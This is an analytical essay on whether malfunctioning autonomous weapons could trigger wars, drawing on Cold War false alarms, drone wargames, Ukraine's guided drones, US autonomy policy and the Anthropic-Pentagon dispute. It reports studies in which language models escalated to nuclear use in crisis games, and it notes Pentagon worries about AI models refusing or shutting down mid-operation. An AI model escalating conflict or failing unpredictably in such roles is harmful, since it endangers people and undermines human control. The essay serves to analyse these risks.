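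On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently registered as rocket flames, much like the glint that sets off a battle in Altmann and Sauer's scenario. The false alarm did not lead to war even though tension was high, a Soviet fighter having shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

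In each false alarm, somebody checked the warning against an independent source before doing anything irreversible. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, told President Carter to expect more malfunctions but said that such "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable mistake. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less confident, arguing that officers might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

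The record of such alarms does not justify Brown's certainty either. At least six occurred between October 1979 and September 1983, counting one in which a radar in Oregon mistook a space object for a submarine's missile. Even if each had carried a 39 percent chance of war, there would have been about a one in twenty chance that all six ended peacefully. The real risk per alarm was probably far lower, since Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence", which implies that many more ended peacefully. But historians can study only the alarms that did not end in nuclear war.

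These false alarms are also easier to resolve than the shootings at the shoal. Other sensors can show that a warning is false by finding no missiles, but a malfunction leaves a real wreck and real bodies. Better sensors would confirm that the boats had fired, but the neighbour would still have to work out why.

### Real missiles that went astray

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. It crossed about 124 kilometres of Pakistani territory in less than four minutes and crashed near Mian Channu. It carried no warhead, and it damaged some property but killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile but had very little time to assess it before it crashed. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back, then held off because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong.

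India said nothing publicly for two days, until after Pakistan had announced the incident. It then expressed regret and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers, saying they had departed from standard procedures, so its first explanation was incomplete at best. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between the two armies, and demanded a joint investigation that never took place.

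India's accidental launch of a missile into Pakistan is the closest historical case to an accidental attack between hostile nuclear powers, and it ended peacefully even though India handled it badly. But there was only one missile, it was unarmed, and the two countries were not in a crisis. Pakistan's leaders could wait for more information because no further attack followed. If the missile had carried a warhead and hit a barracks, they would have had much more reason to act, even though they would have known no more about India's intentions.

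On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile hit the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two men. Early news reports, citing an American intelligence official, blamed Russia, which would have meant that Russia had struck a NATO member. By the next day, the Polish president and NATO's secretary general had said that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Ukraine's president at first insisted that the missile was Russian, but the allies relied on what they knew about its flight. They also had no wish to fight either country.

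A possible accident helped lead to war in 1898. In February of that year the American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour, killing about 260 men. Spain's inquiry blamed an internal explosion, but an American court of inquiry blamed a mine, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. Most historians now think that an internal accident, probably a fire in a coal bunker, was at least as likely as a mine. The explosion did not cause the war by itself, because the United States already had other reasons to fight Spain over Cuba, but the American public was ready to believe in an attack and took the explosion for one.

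Leaders can also believe that an accident was deliberate and still not escalate. An essay in The Forge, an Australian military website, uses Iran Air 655 as evidence that errors lead to escalation. Ayatollah Khomeini called the shootdown a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. But Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later. Some historians think the shootdown helped persuade Iran's leaders that the United States was about to join the war against them. Iran was exhausted and losing, so the belief that the attack was deliberate may have pushed them towards peace.

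### Reiter's three wars

A government that thinks an accident is the beginning of a larger attack might strike to avoid being hit again. Political scientists call a war pre-emptive if the side that starts it does so mainly because it expects an imminent attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. All three also had other causes.

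Preemptive attacks are rare partly because a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose its friends. Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, decided against a first strike in October 1973, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, because she feared losing American support. The neighbour's ministers would have the same concern if they wanted to bomb the base that runs the boats.

Reiter's count is good evidence against the idea that frightened states readily attack each other, but it is less reassuring about accidents than it seems. It shows that three out of 67 wars were pre-emptive, but estimating how often a scare leads to war would require counting the scares, including those that ended quietly. The count also leaves out the most likely way for a malfunction to cause a war, because a government that has already lost five vessels would be retaliating as well as pre-empting.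 For example, Reiter's list of pre-emptive wars does not include the 1937 war between Japan and China. That war grew out of a night-time skirmish near Beijing, which began with unexplained shots and a missing Japanese soldier who soon turned up unharmed.

Critics also object that past restraint depended on human decisions being slow enough to allow checks. Brzezinski had time for three telephone calls, and Pakistan's officers could look at the crash site. In a flash war, the first exchanges would be over before anyone could make such checks. People would still decide whether to widen the fighting, but they would be deciding after more deaths on both sides.

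### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

Few historical cases involve autonomous weapons, so researchers have used wargames, in which people play the governments or commanders in an invented crisis. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran one at RAND, an American research organisation, and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and sometimes showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame."

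In one incident in the game, a player ordered a missile strike meant only to demonstrate power, and an automated defence grid fired back at the launchers. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, reports that this did not cause escalation in the game itself, which seems to conflict with RAND's summary. Wood and RAND may be using "escalation" differently, since the return fire was itself a more violent step, even if the players then went no further.

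Either way, the game shows that this sequence can happen, but not how often it would. Unlike in the malfunction case, the defence grid did what its owner had set it to do, but the opponent had not expected an automatic reply to a warning shot.

Burgess Laird, one of the study's co-authors, made a related argument in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A government sometimes fights less hard to signal that it wants to talk, but weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might attack during the lull. Laird offers this as a possibility, without experimental evidence, but it is relevant to the shoal case. If the owner orders its boats to cease fire to show that the shootings were a mistake, a human officer on the other side may understand. The neighbour's autonomous boats might instead fire on the motionless boats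 because they are easier to hit.

Not every study finds that AI makes crises worse. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) found that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals was unlikely to change how people perceived the risk of escalation. But even a government that isn't alarmed by its rival's AI in general can respond with force when a particular weapon kills its sailors.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

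Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) tested whether people react less violently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional state shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. He told four teams that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three that it had a crew of four, all of whom died.

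None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They preferred diplomatic protests, escorts for later flights or a show of force. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. If losing a crew made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance of this split would be one in 35. The teams' discussions also differed. An officer on a drone team joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", while a colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

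Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who each chose one of five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

Real events fit this pattern fairly well. When Turkey destroyed a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia answered with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone in 2019, President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". He called off strikes he had ordered on Iran, and the United States used a cyberattack instead.

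The players in the wargame were all connected to the American military, faced no real consequences and had no live opponent. Wargames may also encourage people to act. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, President Nixon sent a large naval force but never ordered a strike. All three teams in the game did order one. Lin-Greenberg adds that leaders may shoot at drones more readily if they expect a mild response, and that restraint may fade if a state keeps losing drones.

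His experiment is about losing a drone to an enemy, not about being attacked by a drone, which is what people fear could start an accidental war. At the shoal, the drones kill some of the neighbour's people, so the neighbour's position is closer to that of the three teams that recommended strikes.

The findings about the next step are more reassuring. If the neighbour responds by sinking the autonomous boats, their owner has lost only machines and may well let the matter rest. The crisis could then end after one limited act of revenge. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that Lin-Greenberg's later book says drones create "new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning ways for states to respond without killing anybody. This depends on the neighbour attacking the boats rather than the people who sent them.

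How a state will respond to an accident is uncertain. In February 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. According to The Forge's essay, Israel then bombed the airbase that had launched the drone, although the drone had killed nobody. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli jet during the raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences near Damascus before Russia intervened to calm the situation. But Israel believed that Iran had sent the drone deliberately, so the case is weak evidence of how Israel would have responded to a malfunction.

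A better experiment would tell every team that a foreign autonomous weapon had killed its sailors. Some teams would also learn that the owner blamed a malfunction, and others that a human crew had fired by mistake. Comparing the teams' responses would show whether people forgive a machine's error more or less readily than a person's. A later RAND exercise came closer to this question. Its players faced an AI that had taken control of robots, drones, and water and power supplies, but that is a different problem from an autonomous patrol boat misidentifying an approaching boat.

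Researchers have also tested language models in crisis games. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, cite work by Kenneth Payne in which models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations. In their own game, two nuclear-armed states avoided war, even after one side gained new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when League and Dawson gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their game also let models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they could not say which difference mattered. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts, which provides a human baseline. But these studies concern advice or decisions about whether to escalate. A president can reject a model's advice before anything happens, but would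 learn of a weapon's malfunction only after it had fired.

### Whether uncrewed weapons can calm a crisis

Wood argues that autonomous weapons can help states avoid war, first by giving them an alternative to sending troops when they help another country. In 2022, NATO countries sent Ukraine arms but not troops, for fear of a wider war with Russia. Wood thinks that supplying autonomous weapons would help nearly as much as sending troops, without putting NATO soldiers into the fight. He admits that Russia could declare such deliveries equivalent to sending troops, but doubts it would, because states that sell arms themselves would not want that rule.

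This argument is plausible, but as Wood points out, it applies to a war that has already begun. His second argument is about a crisis in which nobody has yet fired. A state could place autonomous weapons at least 20 kilometres inside its border and announce that they will attack any military vehicle, aircraft or ship that comes that far. As with a clearly marked minefield, an invader would know exactly what to expect and could not hope that the defenders would lose their nerve. Wood would even allow a state to remove the option of human override to make the threat more believable.

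The announcement would also be useful after a malfunction. If one of these weapons attacked something outside the zone, its owner could point out that the attack broke the owner's own published rule, which would be better evidence of a fault than a denial issued only after the attack. The 20 kilometres would also allow for small navigation errors and protect patrols that had got lost.

But Wood's safeguards could themselves fail. He relies on satellite positioning, which an enemy can spoof, to keep the weapons from firing across the border. Without an override, nobody could stop a weapon that had the wrong position. The weapons would also have to distinguish bombers from civilian aircraft that stray deep inside the border. The Korean airliner of 1983 had strayed hundreds of kilometres off course and flown over Kamchatka before a Soviet fighter shot it down near Sakhalin, killing 269 people.

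The plan also needs a border that both sides accept. At the shoal, each country believes it owns the water, so a published exclusion zone would itself look like a provocation. Wood makes a good case for fixed defences on undisputed land, but a much weaker one for armed boats where accidents are most likely.

### "It was a malfunction"

What the owner does after the shootings can tell the neighbour more than a denial would. Suppose the neighbour's ministers think it equally likely that somebody ordered the shootings and that the boats malfunctioned. The owner then switches off every boat near the shoal within an hour, where the neighbour can see it. If an innocent owner would do this 80 percent of the time and a guilty one only 10 percent, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

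0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11 percent.

Stopping the boats is persuasive because a government that wanted the shoal would be giving up its advantage there. If the boats keep running, the same assumptions raise the chance of a deliberate attack to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent. This inference is dangerous because jamming may be preventing the owner from reaching its boats. A neighbour that did not know this, or did not realise that its own jammers were responsible, would take the failure to stop as proof of guilt.

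An owner can also hand over recordings from the boats, invite foreign inspectors or offer compensation before anyone asks. But the neighbour may suspect that the owner edited the recordings, and inspectors might learn how to defeat the boats. Even an honest owner may have no convincing technical explanation, as with the 1979 failure that NORAD could not reproduce. This could happen often with a learned system.

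Autonomy also makes it easier to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. After a crewed ship fires, investigators can question the sailors, some of whom may have witnessed a deliberate order. With an autonomous weapon, a government that wanted to test its neighbour could change one threshold in the software, wait for an attack and blame a bug, and few people would need to know. If the neighbour accepted the story, the government would have learned how it reacts, might have frightened it away from the shoal, and could try again.

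On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia said it had not planned to attack targets in Poland, and its ally Belarus said jamming had sent the drones off course. President Trump suggested the incursion might have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said it was not. The Polish government considered the number of drones too large for an accident, just as five shootings at the shoal would look planned. Yet Poland called for consultations with its allies and did not strike Russia.

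A government that wants to avoid war can publicly accept an explanation it privately doubts. Lin-Greenberg mentions a similar idea from the political scientist Austin Carson, that states can limit escalation by keeping hostile acts out of public view. But if the public has seen coastguards die, it may not let its leaders accept the explanation.

Repeated abuse would make the excuse less useful to everybody. A victim can protect itself to some extent by basing its response on the harm and the pattern of incidents, whatever the cause. It might accept one accident in return for compensation and the removal of the boats, but treat a second as deliberate. This discourages false excuses and gives an honest owner a strong reason to fix the fault, but an honest owner whose software goes wrong twice would be treated as if it had attacked deliberately.

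### Hotlines and agreements on incidents

The Soviet Union and the United States opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1971 agreement, they promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1976 they agreed to use the code name NUCFLASH for urgent messages, in a text the National Security Archive later published. None of these arrangements would cover an accidental shooting by a patrol boat's machine gun.

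Contact between governments does not always calm them. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Carter administration replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable, which Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, considered gratuitously insulting. The Soviets called the reply unsatisfactory. No crisis followed, but an apology and a technical explanation of the error would probably have served both sides better.

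A hotline also helps only if governments use it. India and Pakistan have one between their army operations chiefs. India did not use it in time in March 2022, but the two countries used it to arrange a ceasefire in May 2025, after four days of fighting. China and the United States set up a defence telephone link in 2008, but China's defence minister declined an American call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

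Other agreements are meant to prevent incidents rather than explain them afterwards. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement requires American and Russian crews to keep their distance, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks, and provides for regular meetings between the navies. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 Pacific navies adopted in 2014, has similar rules, but they are voluntary. It covers naval vessels but not coastguards, so it would not apply to the launch at the shoal. Under a 2005 agreement, India and Pakistan notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos.

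These arrangements were apparently all still in place in 2026, though some were not in regular use. The Autonomous Incidents Agreement that *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposed appears not to have been adopted. Governments have shown limited interest in such measures. A US commission on AI warned in 2021 of "unintended conflict escalation" from the unchecked use of autonomous weapons, but devoted only four of its report's 756 pages to a few modest steps to reduce the danger, as the Arms Control Association points out. One of the commission's ideas was to build "tripwires" into automated systems to keep them from escalating a conflict by themselves.

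An agreement for the shoal could require each boat to show by a light whether it may fire without approval. It could also set the distance at which other craft should slow down and a signal for rescuers. The navies would have to reveal a little about their software, and an attacker could imitate a rescuer to get close. They might accept that risk for boats that can take a few hits without anyone dying. The agreement would also need a stop signal that binds both navies and works when the radio does not, such as a coded flash or sound that makes any boat within range cease fire for ten minutes.

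## Whether militaries hold back weapons they cannot predict

A stop signal matters only if navies send armed autonomous boats to places like the shoal. Meier said that a weapon has to be predictable before the Pentagon approves it. This implies only that a state that reviews its weapons well is unlikely to field one it knows might start a fight. Armed forces have now used enough autonomous and nearly autonomous weapons to check this prediction against their record, although they publish little of that record.

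### What would count against the prediction

A counterexample to the prediction that militaries hold back unpredictable weapons would be a weapon in service whose makers or users knew they could not foresee its behaviour. Autonomy alone is not enough, because the Phalanx is autonomous and its users know quite well what it will shoot at. Knowledge that a weapon is unpredictable is hard to document, because it would appear in test reports or soldiers' complaints, which armies rarely release during a war.

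A weapon can also be partly predictable. An officer who launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will hit, but expects it to hit a radar. A fairer test is therefore whether users could say roughly what kind of target the weapon would attack, and where.

Evidence that militaries hold back weapons they cannot predict has to meet a similar standard. The Ukrainian soldiers who gave up the Altius drone did so because it was unreliable rather than unpredictable, so their decision does not support the prediction.

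### Weapons that officers did not trust

The US Navy carried the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile from the early 1980s to the 1990s. The missile flew beyond the horizon, searched an area with its own radar and attacked a ship that matched its target. A flight to its full range of about 450 kilometres took roughly half an hour. A warship doing 30 knots could move 28 kilometres in that time, and a merchant ship could take its place. No crew ever fired the missile in combat, and Scharre reports in *Army of None* (2018) that naval officers were reluctant to use it because they could not be sure what it would find.

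The Navy then withdrew the missile, though it had also lost most of its purpose when the Soviet fleet disappeared. The case supports the claim that commanders dislike unpredictable weapons. It is weaker evidence that reviews keep such weapons out of service, since the missile had been in service for about a decade.

With its Brimstone missile, Britain gave up autonomy that it had already paid for. The missile could search for armoured vehicles with its own radar, but the air force could not use it in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to direct each strike. In 2008 Britain ordered a modified version that could also follow a laser beam a person pointed at the target.

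The US Army was even more cautious with SWORDS, a small remote-controlled robot with a machine gun. It sent three to Iraq in 2007 but never let them fire. Kevin Fahey, the official in charge, said the following year that a gun had moved without a command. The maker replied that this had happened only in tests before deployment, and that it had fixed the faults. Fahey also said that one really bad accident could delay such a technology by 10 or 20 years, so the people who run a programme have their own reason to be cautious.

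American drone makers have also limited what their products do. Just Security describes the Altius and the early Switchblade 600 as giving users more control than the technology required. It adds that such policies often stem from technical limits, including unexpected interactions with the surroundings and the danger of hacking. The restraint may therefore weaken as the technology improves. That would follow from Meier's reasoning, because he objected to unpredictability rather than autonomy.

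All of these armed forces could wait, because they had other weapons that did the same job and none of them was fighting for its country's survival.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives onto its target. In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting there a year earlier, in which the Tripoli government's forces had driven back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that retreating soldiers and supply convoys had been hunted down by combat drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, without specifying which. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

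The panel did not say that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone, although many news stories presented the episode as the first such killing. It described no particular attack by a Kargu-2 and named no victim. The word "or" in its account means that larger drones with human pilots could have caused all the casualties.

The missing data link also leaves two possibilities open. An operator might have chosen each target on a screen and let the drone finish its dive alone, as a Switchblade can, or the drone might have searched an area and picked a target itself. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests the second, but it may describe what the drone could do rather than what it did. Wreckage can prove that a Kargu-2 was there, but usually not which mode it was in.

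STM, which makes the Kargu-2, disputes that the drone acted autonomously. According to Just Security, STM says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes in full. STM knows the drone best, but it also has an interest in denying that the drone selected human targets on its own.

Even if the drones did pick their own targets, the panel's account does not show that anyone knew their behaviour was unpredictable. The Kargu-2 is therefore not a clear counterexample to the prediction that militaries hold back such weapons. It does expose a gap in the argument from weapons reviews. The drones reached Libya in breach of an arms embargo, and even if Turkey had checked them, the fighters who launched them probably had no weapons review of their own.

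### Terminal guidance in Ukraine and Russia

Most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine use a fairly simple technique called terminal guidance. A pilot wearing video goggles flies a small drone towards a target, such as a truck. Jamming or a hill often cuts the radio link just before impact, when the drone is near the ground, so the pilot marks the truck on the screen beforehand. Software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame, without having to identify it as a truck, and steers the drone to keep it in the centre.

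The software can mistakenly switch to a similar shape nearby, or lose the truck in smoke. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which leaves little time for it to do anything unexpected. The pilot has seen the target and knows within a few hundred metres where the explosion will be. Armies that use such drones behave more or less as Meier would expect.

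Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 study for CSIS that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI functions. The number then grew quickly, and in July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year.

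These success rates are the closest thing to a public error rate, but they don't show how often drones hit the wrong target, which matters most here. If 25 drones in 100 fail to hit their targets, most of the 25 probably end up in a field. Nobody has published how many hit an ambulance or a friendly vehicle instead.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, used more autonomy but kept the task narrow. According to Just Security, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could adjust their course after losing the signal, rank targets by computer vision and explode on impact without further orders. Few other things look like large bombers parked at a military airfield, so the planners could predict fairly well what the drones would hit.

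A few weapons have gone further. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had already attacked on a small scale without human approval. The maker of the swarm used near Bakhmut expected it to kill everything in the chosen area. Though worrying for other reasons, the swarm is therefore an odd counterexample to Meier.

Russia's V2U drone is the best candidate for a weapon that a military used without being able to predict its behavior. Ukrainian military intelligence examined captured V2Us in 2025 and reported finding a commercial AI computing module and software that navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. If the software also selects targets, as reported, the V2U is the kind of weapon that is hardest to test. But Russia has not published its test results, and outsiders do not know how its officers expected the drone to behave.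 They may have tested it well, tested it badly, or not cared whether it was predictable.

### Control against jamming, cost and haste

Commanders have good reasons to keep control of the decision to fire. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes one from his time leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In August 2009, twenty hours into a battle, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. He concludes that software could have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but that a person should still decide. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on land, where a figure at a window may be aiming a rifle or hanging out washing.

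Human judgment failed in his own example, so the example does not prove that a machine would have done worse. It is better evidence of how officers think. A leader who has wounded his own men and told his commander that the decision was his will be reluctant to leave the next one to a program whose decisions he cannot question.

Jamming, however, gives militaries a reason to use such weapons. At the midpoints of Bondar's estimated ranges, 15 of every 100 drones without terminal guidance hit their targets, compared with 75 of every 100 with it. A unit that needs 75 hits therefore has to launch 500 drones without terminal guidance or 100 with it. If one guided drone in 100 strayed onto something its pilot did not choose, the unit would make about one mistaken attack for every 75 hits. Most officers would probably accept that rate at a front line where nearly every vehicle in view is hostile,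 but they should not accept it at the shoal, where none is.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Since 2024 both armies have flown drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed. They have used these drones in large numbers even though the fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag. This suggests that soldiers keep a person in control when they have a practical way to do so.

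Time limits the testing of cheap drones more than money does. If every trial destroyed a $500 drone, 30,000 trials would cost $15 million, compared with $30 billion for the same number of trials with $1 million missiles. But at 100 flights a day the drone trials would take 300 days, and a wartime developer may change the software every few weeks, long before the trials are finished.

Rivalry adds to the pressure on militaries to field weapons they cannot predict. The Congressional Research Service notes that American leaders have said they may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do. A government that believes this may accept a weapon it would otherwise send back for more work, and its rival may do the same for the same reason.

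### Whether reviews survive a war

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lets the deputy secretary waive the senior officials' review in cases of urgent military need, although the legal review must still take place. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report such waivers, in a provision titled *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. A waiver may be reasonable if soldiers are dying for lack of a defence, but it removes the senior officials' review when a government is most tempted to field a half-tested weapon.

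Haste can affect reviews even without a formal waiver. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive to speed up the purchase of counter-drone weapons, a spokesperson said that the task force in charge "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". These weapons have a fairly narrow task, so it makes more sense to hurry with them than with most others. But Patriot also had a narrow task, and its crews hit friendly aircraft.

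In *Winning by the Rules*, a commentary on improving weapons reviews, Wood and Hamilton (2026) say that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries can, which they treat as a familiar lesson of the war in Ukraine. A review that takes a year cannot keep up with software that changes every month. Ukraine reportedly shortened its approval of new drones from years to weeks.

War gives armies a great deal of experience that peacetime reviewers lack. An army that launches thousands of drones a day soon learns which ones crash, and its engineers can correct faults within days. But this experience weeds out unreliable weapons much better than unpredictable ones. A pilot notices when a drone fails to arrive. If an autonomous drone destroys the wrong house behind enemy lines, however, the strike also destroys the evidence, and the army that launched it may never find out.

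### Directive 3000.09 since 2023

The 2023 revision of the US Defense Department's autonomous weapons policy changed less than many people expected. Michael Horowitz, who then oversaw the policy, called the changes minor. He told reporters that the directive did not cover early research, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the basic structure was the same, and considered the policy an inadequate response to the dangers. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had noted before the revision that, contrary to a common belief, the policy never required a human "in the loop".

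Under one of the new exemptions, supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels already on operations no longer need the senior review, provided they attack objects and not people. American versions of the patrol boats at the shoal might qualify while operators could supervise them by radio. The boats would still need the ordinary legal and safety reviews, but they might never go before the senior officials, who are the most likely to ask whether the boats could start a war.

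It is not publicly known how often the senior review has taken place or stopped a weapon. The Pentagon promised to be a "transparent global leader" in policies on autonomous weapons in the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. Nine months later, DefenseScoop (2023) asked again whether any autonomous weapon had gone through the review, and the Pentagon would not say. As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but no official denial either. It also mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, which could eventually produce such a weapon.

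The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version of the directive and says earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" on military AI. It also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended conditions. That standard of robustness is demanding for a learned classifier and close to what Meier said a weapon needed. The memorandum does not specify how reliable a system must be.

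The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new directive. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had asked Hegseth in June how the department would prevent a rushed rewrite from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would turn the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require ways for operators to intervene and set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If people outside the government could read the register, it would supply much of the evidence they now lack. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also makes DOT&E responsible for checking the weapons. Hegseth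 had already shrunk this test office, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funds by two-thirds.

### Buying drones in large numbers

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. But the plan might speed up decisions about lethal autonomy, according to *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023). One operator cannot fly hundreds of drones by hand, so a force that buys thousands has to automate at least their movement.

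The Pentagon's Replicator program delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline instead of the planned thousands. The shortfall is not good evidence of restraint, because supply and integration problems appear to explain most of it. In late 2025 the Pentagon set a larger goal, planning to spend about $1 billion on more than 300,000 small attack drones, with the price expected to fall from about $5,000 each to about $2,300. Human pilots can fly such drones, so the purchase alone is weak evidence about autonomy.

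In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first working capability. The command's stated mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and to focus on "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy's losses should cost more than American ones. The mission statement does not mention predictability, though such statements are short and the directive still applies to the new command. But the commander will answer for the number of drones delivered by a certain date, and nobody has set a comparable target for avoiding mistakes.

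A single headquarters could also help by keeping one record of failures for all the services and refusing to buy from a company whose drones behaved erratically. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Hegseth had already put one manager in charge of buying uncrewed systems. But if that manager chose a single guidance program for all of them, every system would share its faults.

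### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out over reliability with Anthropic, which had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounts that the Pentagon wanted to be able to use the company's Claude models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

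Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability. The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no wish to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but the department objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out.

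After the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the risk that an operation could fail because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

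Both sides therefore worried about unpredictable behaviour. Anthropic feared that a model might attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon feared that one might refuse to work during a battle. The June memorandum addresses the Pentagon's fear. It tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This removes one source of surprise, but also means a maker who discovers a dangerous fault cannot simply switch the system off.

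The dispute counts somewhat against Meier's argument but does not refute it. A developer said its model was not reliable enough for a certain use, and the Pentagon insisted on the right to decide that for itself. Putting such a model in charge of a weapon would have come close to the counterexample described earlier, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon did so. A department with a good review process might demand permission for a use and then find the model unfit for it.

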